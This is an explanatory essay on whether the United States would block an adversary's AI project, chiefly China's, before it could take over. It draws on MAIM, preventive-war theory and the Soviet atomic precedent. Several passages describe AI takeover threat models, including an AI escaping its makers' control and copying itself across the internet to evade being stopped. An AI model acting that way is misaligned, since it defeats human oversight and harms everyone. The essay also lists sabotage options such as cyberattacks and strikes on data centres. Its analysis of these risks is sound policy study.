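# Would the United States stop an adversary's AI project before it could take over?

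## What the question asks

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeover happens when a state uses very advanced AI, or an AI system acts on its own, to gain lasting control over everyone else. American companies lead the field and Chinese companies follow. Many arguments about how a takeover might happen therefore include a prediction about whether the US government would stop an adversary's AI project before it became strong enough to take over. The adversary is nearly always China. The policy researcher Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, regards Russia as unable to compete in AI, though it might be readier to attack other countries' projects for that reason.

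The commentary in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), predicts that leaders who understood the threat would probably act against rogue AI projects, if necessary with limited military force. Airstrikes are a last resort, but they must be available for the treaty to deter anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they accept that either might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive lead, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

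Suppose American companies agreed to halt work on their strongest AI systems for a year to make them safer. If the US government would reliably stop any foreign project that came close to takeover, the halt would cost money and slow scientific progress, but no foreign rival would seize control in the meantime. Otherwise, a Chinese company that kept working could use the year to catch up or pull ahead, and the danger would have moved to a country where American safety rules do not apply.

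### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between a superintelligence and a human might resemble the gap between a human and a frog.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They depend on compute, the chips and data centres on which they train and run AI. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the weights, and anyone who copies this file has the model.

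Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Each better system would speed up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues describe how this feedback loop could operate in software, chip design and chip manufacturing, and they think the coding agents AI engineers now rely on may be its early stages. Whether the loop would lead to runaway progress is disputed. If it did, Washington might have far less time to act effectively after the first warning.

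An AI has takeover capability if it, or whoever controls it, could impose its will on all other powers despite their resistance. AGI does not necessarily have this capability. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the first state to build AGI would not dominate automatically. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and it could sometimes fail to do so.

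A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that any state could achieve this, because it would first have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could tolerate. Delaney similarly argues that even an ingenious attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

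If the doubters are right, there may be no takeover by a state to prevent. Governments could still fight over the possibility of one, because they act on what they fear, and Patell and Guest think this fear may grow as AI improves.

### Domination by a state and loss of control

A takeover could mean that a government uses AI to dominate all the others, or that an AI escapes its makers' control and pursues goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues describe the difference in terms from international relations. States now live in anarchy, with no ruler above them. A state with superintelligence might become that ruler, or a superintelligence that nobody controlled might. An uncontrolled superintelligence could do terrible harm merely by using resources that people need, even if it hated no one.

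Whether a state could use AI to dominate its rivals depends on how far ahead its AI is. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States supremacy, and that China would probably not lose its independence if its AI always stayed nearly as good. Likewise, a Chinese project that remained a year behind the American ones would be badly placed to dominate the United States.

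A Chinese project that trails its American rivals could still lose control of a dangerous system, because that risk depends on how capable the system is and how careful its makers are. Stronger American AI might contain the escaped system, but a lead wouldn't guarantee it. An American government that worried only about domination could therefore tolerate a trailing Chinese project that a government worried about loss of control would want to stop.

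The adversary's motives also depend on whether its leaders or the AI itself would take over. Leaders in Beijing might want to dominate, and would resist any attempt to prevent it. But they would have no reason to want an AI that escapes their control, so a convincing warning might persuade them to stop the project without a missile strike.

Once a superintelligence had escaped, though, bombing might not stop it, because it could copy itself across the internet. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it reached superintelligence.

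### What counts as blocking

Blocking is any deliberate US action that keeps an adversary's project from reaching takeover capability. The possible measures run from trade rules to acts of war:

- Denying inputs. The most familiar example is a restriction on sales of advanced chips. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* describes a bipartisan bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would write congressional review of such sales into law.
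- Preventing theft. This covers guarding weights against spies. It also covers action against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, another bill in the same article, addresses distillation by Chinese companies.
- Covert sabotage. Delaney's list of what China might do to American AI works equally well with the roles exchanged. It begins with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, goes on to deniable damage such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, and includes the assassination of leading researchers.
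- Open attack. Delaney's list continues with conventional missiles against data centres and power supplies, then tactical nuclear weapons, and finally nuclear explosions at high altitude that would wreck electronics across a continent.

A threat also counts if it makes the adversary give up. Delay is harder to classify. Delaney treats sabotage as successful if it sets the victim's AI back by at least six months, which is a reasonable test of whether an attack had an effect. But a six-month delay would keep a project from reaching takeover capability only if something removed the danger in that time, such as an agreement or a large advance in American defences. Otherwise the United States would have to attack again.

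Open attack has had most of the publicity. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the CNAS report as suggesting that the United States carry out such an attack, but the passages it quotes are more cautious. Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author, thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missile and bomb strikes the most dangerous option. In its summary, CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, which suggests that even specialists in Washington consider the question unsettled.

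Preventive and pre-emptive attacks are often confused. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a hostile reply in a Chinese state newspaper, complained that CNAS had raised the possibility of a "preemptive strike". Bombing data centres to stop China from building AGI first would be preventive, because it does not assume that China is about to attack. The case for starting a preventive war is weaker because it rests on a forecast of what a technology will do and how its owner will use it, whereas a president considering pre-emption can look for missiles being fuelled or troops moving up.

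### Staying ahead is a different thing

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that the United States must do everything to stop China from getting there first took hold in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. That could mean either of two quite different policies, blocking China's progress or having American labs move faster.

China may also fail through its own mistakes, or hardly try. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A Chinese delay for any of these reasons would not show that Washington was willing to use force or able to use it well. Export controls may be part of the reason for the American lead, but a government's refusal to sell chips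 does not show that it would bomb data centers.

The distinction would matter most if an adversary arrived first or close behind, which could happen in several ways even though the United States is ahead now.

Theft is the most direct route. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, neither AI labs nor existing data centres are secure enough to keep model weights from state spies. A thief would gain years of work at once but would still need chips to run and improve the model. Delaney thinks China's shortage of compute might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models.

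A project could also grow in secret. The talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. AGI requires compute, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world have for ordinary reasons. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that an American project would be detected, because its computing would reveal it to anyone monitoring energy use and rivals would track where notable researchers went. Both points can be true, since a very large data centre is hard to hide but the work inside it may be much easier to conceal.

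An algorithmic advance could let a rival do more with fewer chips. Delaney would find a large jump surprising, given how steadily AI has improved. He also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, which might push China towards new designs that need less compute. He sees this as a possible weakness, since China could end up working on the wrong thing, but it would become a strength if one of the designs worked.

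Finally, the United States might slow down. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single project under American leadership, includes a crisis in which the project has paused its most advanced training because of imminent catastrophic risk. Foreign labs would not have to pause, and many would be following behind. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release with open weights, so anyone can download them.

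### When the leader is the attacker

Most writing on this subject is about the opposite case, in which a trailing state attacks the leader. Patell and Guest worry that adversaries might attack the United States because they fear what it would do with powerful AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for plans in case a nuclear-armed adversary threatens to strike the American project. Delaney assesses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that great powers will sabotage, and so deter, any rival's bid for AI dominance. He too assumes that the United States leads and China attacks, but he adds that similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed.

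A state leading in AI could attack a trailing rival's project, but its incentives would differ from those of a trailing state. A trailing state that expects the leader to dominate it may see no alternative to attacking. The leader can try to go faster instead, and as long as that keeps it ahead, an attack looks like a needless risk. The leader also has more to lose if data centres become accepted targets, because it owns more of them.

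A bargain would also be harder to reach. Delaney argues that a China alarmed enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI. If China attacked but kept racing to build AI, he expects that the United States would escalate. If the United States bombed Chinese data centres while its own labs carried on, it would be in the same position as China in that case, and China would have little reason to back down.

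Some considerations favour the country that is ahead. Its AI may give it better tools for sabotage, and a rival with less compute has less to spare. Fear of an escaped AI could also prompt a government to act even if it was comfortably ahead.

Fear of domination would become urgent only when Washington learned that it had lost its lead or was about to lose it. The most likely ways to lose it quickly are theft, a hidden project and a sudden algorithmic advance. American intelligence would have the least warning in these cases, so the United States might know least about the project when it had the strongest reason to attack it.

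### Five conditions

Delaney's estimate for a Chinese attack shows how quickly such conditions lower the overall probability. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. Given that, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by six months or more, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement about a different attacker, so they should not be used to estimate the chance that the United States would stop an adversary's project.

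An American effort to block the project has its own five conditions for success. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the real chance of success could be higher because a government that fails with one measure may be able to try another.

Washington must notice the project, which means learning what a data centre is doing as well as where it stands.

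The United States must then judge the project dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Persuading them otherwise is risky, because the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) observes in discussing a study from the research organisation RAND. Even policymakers who believed in superintelligence would struggle to say when a project had gone too far, because AI improves gradually, with no single event comparable to a missile launch.

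To stop the project, the United States must decide to act, and an open attack would be against a country with nuclear weapons. The action must also work, and Delaney says a project might survive by using hardened underground data centres or spreading training over many sites.

All this would have to happen before the project could take over. Delaney thinks a watchful rival could probably respond if AI took months or years to go from automating its own research to superintelligence. A sudden jump could take the rival by surprise.

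## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The theory of preventive war gives the best reason to expect that Washington would act. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that know roughly how a war between them would end should prefer a settlement that gives each side what it would have won. James Fearon argued in 1995 that such a settlement can fail because of a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, so a declining state may choose to fight while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell extended the argument in 2006, and Patell and Guest cite his paper as the canonical example of a power shift that leads to conflict even when both sides have complete information.

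### Promises that a stronger state could break

In an example with invented numbers, a declining state and its rival divide 100 units of wealth this year and another 100 next year. If they fought now, the declining state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, the winner would take everything in both years, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. The declining state could therefore expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units from war.

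Next year the rising state will have a new weapon and a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will accept no less than 80 in a settlement, which leaves at most 20 for the declining state. Even if the rising state gave up all 100 this year to keep the peace, the declining state would get at most 100 + 20 = 120 over the two years. That is less than the 130 it could expect from attacking now, so it attacks.

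Both states would be better off if the rising state could bind itself to hand over 70 each year. The declining state would get 140 and the rising state 60, compared with the 130 and 50 they can expect from war. But nothing will stop the rising state from demanding its 80 next year. The problem disappears if the shift in power is smaller. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only from 30 to 70 per cent, it would settle for 60 next year, and the declining state could get up to 140 without fighting.

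Superintelligence might shift power further and faster than any earlier weapon. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why this would make promises especially hard to believe. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could make a state so rich and strong that the penalties for breaking its promise, such as sanctions, no longer deter it. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and the old ones may want more once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest wrote about American promises to adversaries, but an American president would have the same doubts about a promise from Beijing.

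Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a government may attack a rival on suspicion alone if the rival could be arming in secret. When the government can see the programme, the threat of attack may be enough to deter the rival, which expects to lose the programme before it yields anything. But a rival that can easily hide its programme may gamble on finishing it unnoticed. The government knows this, so it may end up attacking a state that was not arming at all.

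### When an attack would be worth its cost

A government that cannot rely on promises has to compare the cost of an attack with the loss it might avert. Let q be the probability that the rival's project is real and near to takeover capability, L the loss if it succeeds, d the probability that an attack averts this loss, and C the cost of attacking. A government that does nothing expects to lose q × L. If it attacks, it pays C for certain and still suffers the loss when the project is real and the attack fails, so it expects to lose q × (1 − d) × L + C. Attacking is the better choice when

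q × d × L > C.

The two illustrations below use invented numbers, with the loss from a takeover set at 100.

| | Open strike | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the project succeeds (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the attack (C) | 20 | 2 |
| Chance that the attack averts the loss (d) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The attack is worthwhile if q exceeds | 0.4 | 0.1 |

For the open strike, q × 0.5 × 100 has to exceed 20, so q must exceed 0.4. For sabotage, q × 0.2 × 100 has to exceed 2, so q need only exceed 0.1. Sabotage is much less likely to work in this example, but a government would lose so little by trying it that it could reasonably do so on weak evidence.

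The open strike is better than sabotage only when q is above 0.6. At 0.6, each has an expected net benefit of 10, and above that the strike's greater effectiveness outweighs its greater downsides. A government that followed the rule would therefore use sabotage across a wide range of suspicion levels and fire missiles only when it was fairly sure.

With these figures, an open strike can avert at most 50 units of expected loss. Under the rule, a strike expected to cause more loss than that is not justified, even if the government is completely certain about the project. Most of the loss from a strike would come from the risk of nuclear war. If a government regards nuclear war as three times as bad as foreign domination, a 17 per cent chance of one would be enough to rule out the strike.

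One weakness of the rule is that it compares attacking now with never attacking. A government that expects better intelligence next month may want to wait even when q is above the threshold. Waiting is less attractive if the rival is moving its computers underground, because d falls as the project becomes harder to hit.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

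Their premises closely match the terms of the rule. The loss would be enormous, because a state with the only superintelligence might dominate the others or lose control of the system. The chance of averting this loss is good, because advanced AI projects are easy to sabotage. The initial burden on the attacker can be low, because it can start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and in the worst case wider hostilities.

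Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will by default respond to a rival's bid for dominance with sabotage. They also recommend a version of this behaviour, and advise governments on how to make the resulting stand-off stable. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation because critics have confused them. Only the prediction is evidence about what Washington would do, though the recommendation would make sabotage easier if governments followed it. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places and less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and interfere without missiles. Washington could hardly count on Beijing to leave its projects exposed in this way.

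Delaney restates the prediction as three claims, and it is his estimates for these that multiply to about 25 per cent. With the United States as the attacker, they become:

1. Washington expects China to disempower it almost totally if China alone develops superintelligence.
2. Given this fear, Washington sabotages or attacks Chinese AI projects.
3. Beijing then backs down instead of risking a world war.

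In support of the first claim, Delaney points out that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automated its AI research. Against it, he observes that spying on a project is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do. An intelligence service could follow a Chinese project closely and still underestimate it.

There are more objections to the second claim. A government may decide not to attack because it fears escalation or expects to catch up soon enough anyway. There is also no clear red line for when to attack, though Delaney replies that a vague one can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never fire. He adds that attacks on AI sites would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting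 over Taiwan.

Reversing the roles changes the third claim most. Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because its government would still have to answer to voters, who care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. Beijing does not answer to voters, so that reason does not apply to it. The United States would not need Beijing's agreement to block China's project as long as the sabotage worked, but without an agreement it would have to repeat the sabotage whenever China rebuilt.

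### The reply to the critics

Six months after the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. One group, led by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman, had argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, while a state that ignores it loses the programme only if the sabotage succeeds. On the figures above for covert sabotage, a state that ignored the threat would keep its programme four times out of five. Ignoring the threat therefore seems the better choice, unless an attack does some further harm.

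Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on despite the threat. They think the threat would still be useful because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. The rival might also choose less dangerous methods if other states aimed their threats at the most dangerous ones. And if it protected its project while refusing to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions. These effects would probably slow the project and leave the rival's adversary better informed, but they might not stop it, so the more violent options on the escalation ladder would remain.

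Critics also complained that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state would sabotage a project it saw as an imminent threat whether or not anyone had attacked, and the sabotage could disable a training run even if it was anonymous. They call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. On the usual definitions it is preventive, because the rival is not about to strike. They deliberately blur this distinction by arguing that other states can treat a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as itself an act of war.

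Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation, as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, had warned that this process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. They also think that early, mild sabotage could show a rival where the line is. All this assumes that a state can tell what its rival's AIs are doing, which critics doubt.

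They respond to the objection that governments lack the foresight to act by arguing that intelligence agencies spy on rivals anyway, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. This argument is persuasive for the lowest steps of the ladder. The United States would probably have some plan for disrupting Chinese data centres, and officials might use it without first settling whether superintelligence is possible. The argument is much weaker evidence that a president would approve a missile strike.

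Some critics agree that the danger is real but oppose threatening preventive war to address it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from the newsletter of a RAND initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used much the same theory but reached a less alarming conclusion. They identified variables that influence the decision to attack, worked through three scenarios in which pressures to attack might lead to war, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. That finding is unchanged in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

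Import AI quotes the four variables from that version. The first is the size, speed and permanence of the expected shift in power, which mostly determines L. The second is how well the available kinds of attack would work (d), and the third is what they would cost (C). The fourth is how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that the rival would make extreme demands once it was stronger. A government that expects to fight China eventually will give less weight to the cost of war when it considers an early attack, because it expects to bear that cost anyway.

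Burdette and Demelash found the risk of attack highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be quick and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

They consider preventive war relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival's. If American companies reached AGI first, the United States would have a monopoly to protect.

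Once the leader has AGI and its rival is about to get it, speeding up no longer preserves the leader's monopoly, so the earlier point that a leader can speed up instead of attacking doesn't apply. Under the threshold rule, the leader may also have other reasons to attack. A government that already has AGI knows the technology works, and it can use its own AI to find targets and write malicious code. Its q and d are therefore both likely to be higher than those of a government that is still behind.

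The finding is about relative likelihood, so it is consistent with a low overall risk. It concerns war and preventive attack, and offers little guidance about sanctions or covert hacking. Someone could accept everything Burdette and Demelash say about the risk of war and still expect Washington to use sanctions or hacking to block a Chinese project.

### When waiting offers no safety

A rival might continue its AI project despite fearing a catastrophe, so a state could not rely on that fear to make an attack unnecessary. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in 2025) shows how this could happen in a model of two states racing to deploy AGI. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying before the rival does, and neither state in the model can attack the other.

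Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage that each side suffers if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the two payoffs are:

- Deploying first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π) × D

An AI that escapes control harms everyone, so the damage from a catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever π × V exceeds I, however large the catastrophe would be.

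Suppose π is 0.5, D is 100, I is 10 and V is 100. The state that deploys first can expect to lose 10, while the state that waits can expect to lose 50. Both therefore prefer to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from a V of 20, above which deploying first is better than waiting, to a V of 120, above which the first state can expect to gain from deploying. If the damage doubled to 200, the lower limit would stay at 20 but the upper one would rise to 220, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy against their own interest.

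Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a state that doesn't attack survives as long as its rival doesn't attack either. There, the damage a war would cause is only a reason not to attack, so states are more restrained when that damage would be greater.

The result depends on a catastrophe being equally likely and equally bad whether a state leads or follows, and on the winner taking nearly everything. If the loser kept 40 per cent of the value, the point at which racing becomes attractive would rise from 20 to 100 in the example. The model also begins with the race already under way, so each state assumes that the other will deploy if it waits.

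If Tan's players could attack each other, they would be tempted to. In the example, a state would do better by stopping its rival and then holding back than by racing or waiting, provided the attack was reliable and the state lost less than 10 by carrying it out. If it stopped its rival but then deployed its own unsafe AI, it would still face the catastrophe.

Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, as many Americans do when they compare their companies with Chinese ones. Such a state sees an additional benefit in going first, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the damage is 100 and the difference is ten percentage points, this benefit is 10, which covers the entire cost of deployment in the example. The state's confidence in its own work would strengthen the case for sabotage in the same way, whether or not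 it was justified.

In other models, shared danger is more likely to lead to restraint. In RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, safe development becomes a stable outcome once the expected harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the two sides in the RAND game choose before the race begins. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China each move once, and both choose sabotage. When he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, conditions for cooperation can appear. Whether shared danger leads to restraint therefore depends heavily on when the players move and what they can do, both of which the modeller has to assume.

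### Reassurance as an alternative

If states attack because they can't trust a rival's promises, the rival might avoid an attack by making its promises more believable. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could show its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy, a strategy they call restraint. The United States could make a public pledge, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Patell and Guest also describe "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make domination very difficult or impossible afterwards.

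A state that was certain to gain overwhelming power would find it very hard to reassure its rivals, because of the power shift and type shift problems. But Patell and Guest argue that adversaries are unlikely to be certain of that outcome. An adversary may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the leading state is on course to get one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy others.

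Suppose Washington gave each of these an even chance in the case of China. The probability of all three would be 12.5 per cent, just above the illustrative threshold for covert sabotage. If Beijing's reassurances then lowered the third probability to 30 per cent, the combined probability would fall to 7.5 per cent, below the threshold. Beijing would not need to win Washington's complete trust, and it might not need to keep Washington reassured for long if Washington expected to catch up or gain some other advantage.

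Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a nuclear war. But a state trying to reassure a rival about AI would have to address the rival's fears about its companies as well as its government. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power, and American officials might view Chinese labs in the same way.

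A state's promise about how it will use its AI doesn't reduce the danger from an AI it can't control, so Washington could believe Beijing's promises and still have reason to stop a careless project. A reassurance that worked would make Washington less likely to block a project, even if the reassurance was insincere. Anyone who relies on Washington to stop a dangerous Chinese project therefore has to consider that Beijing might talk it out of acting.

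### The premises in dispute

The most contested premise is that losing the race would leave a nuclear-armed country at the winner's mercy. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon, whose early work underlies the case for preventive war, disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near the attacker's cities.

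Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a country could keep that much protection after a rival built AGI, he argues, fear of the rival's AGI would not justify a pre-emptive attack. Whether he is right depends on how far superintelligence could overcome obstacles that look insurmountable to people. Fearon thinks there is little point in debating policy if one may assume that superintelligence could have any ability physics allows. On that assumption, he says, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary.

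Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do.

Fearon also leaves out loss of control, saying he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose. An escaped AI might have none, so nuclear weapons might not deter it.

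Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead, because the two have been only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Critics also question how much an attack would delay a project and whether the fighting would stay limited.

Nuclear weapons affect both sides of the threshold rule. If China's AI could never overcome the American arsenal, the United States would have less to lose from Chinese superintelligence, so L would be smaller. If it could, L would be very large. In both cases, China's own nuclear weapons would still work on the day of an American attack, so a large L would not make the attack less dangerous for the United States.

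## Why the United States did not attack the Soviet atomic programme

For four years after the Second World War, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without facing nuclear retaliation. It had tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, its leaders expected the Soviets to build one too, and relations with Moscow soon turned hostile. But the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

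No later president has had such a good opportunity to stop a dangerous rival, so the case is evidence against any claim that Washington would do so automatically. How strong that evidence is depends on why President Harry Truman's government held back. Some of its reasons no longer apply, and others are stronger now.

### Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last

A government that wants to strike before a rival finishes a weapon has to know roughly when the rival will finish. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that American estimates for a Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In November he told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy.

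Many of the physicists gave lower figures. Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviets might take six years to build a bomb, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five, which meant about 1951. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, still thought in 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come".

The people with the most access to secrets tended to make the worst forecasts. Groves knew that his buying organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too damaged for such a large project. Gordin considers him right about the obstacles but wrong about Stalin, who could force the whole economy to serve the project however much civilians suffered. Groves also seems to have ignored the help that Soviet spies were getting from inside the Manhattan Project, though he knew more about the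 spying than most people did.

Forecasters rarely specified whether they were predicting a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. This vagueness made it easy to agree on "five years", and people who said five years in 1945 were still saying five years in 1949.

The government also had few ways to check on the Soviet programme. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, Gordin said that Truman abolished the wartime intelligence service in September 1945 and that the CIA was founded only two years later. The West had no spies inside the Soviet Union.

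### Blocking without war

The United States did try to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union by peaceful means. It bought uranium to keep it out of Soviet hands, much like today's restrictions on chips, and Gordin believes this significantly hampered the Soviet project. The purchases could not stop the project, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

The United States also proposed an international agreement. A report that Oppenheimer helped draft recommended an international authority that would own all the world's nuclear material, which would have meant a form of nuclear disarmament for the United States. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in 1946 because he wanted someone conservative senators would trust. This account comes from the physicist Frank von Hippel's review of Gordin's book on the period (American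 Scientist, 2010).

Baruch's changes made the proposal easier to reject. Most importantly, he insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan "a veiled monopoly for the United States". His objection was a version of the commitment problem, since the Soviets would have had to stop their own work first and trust the Americans to disarm later.

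After this failure, nobody in Washington thought it useful to negotiate with Moscow about nuclear weapons. If the United States still wanted to prevent a Soviet bomb, it would have to use force.

### The test of August 1949

In July 1948 the CIA's director told Truman that a Soviet atomic test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and that the most probable date was mid-1953. American intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion a year later, six weeks before the first Soviet test. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, after the test had taken place (Burr 2009, National Security Archive).

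The error was almost four years counting from the most probable date, though the director told Congress that it was only "a few months", apparently counting from the earliest. The analysts erred partly because they failed to consider information from the CIA's own officers, who had obtained details of a plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that made a special form of calcium used to produce uranium metal.

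The Air Force was somewhat lucky to detect the test, because its monitoring network had been running routinely only since the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters, which set off the network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. On 9 September, according to a document published by Foreign Policy, the CIA's director informed Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. Further flights, laboratory analysis and rainwater samples from Alaska and Washington confirmed that a plutonium bomb had exploded, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

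A network like this could reveal a bomb only after it was finished. A president who wanted to attack before the first test would have had to rely on the estimates. If he had believed them and planned a strike for 1952, it would have come three years after the test.

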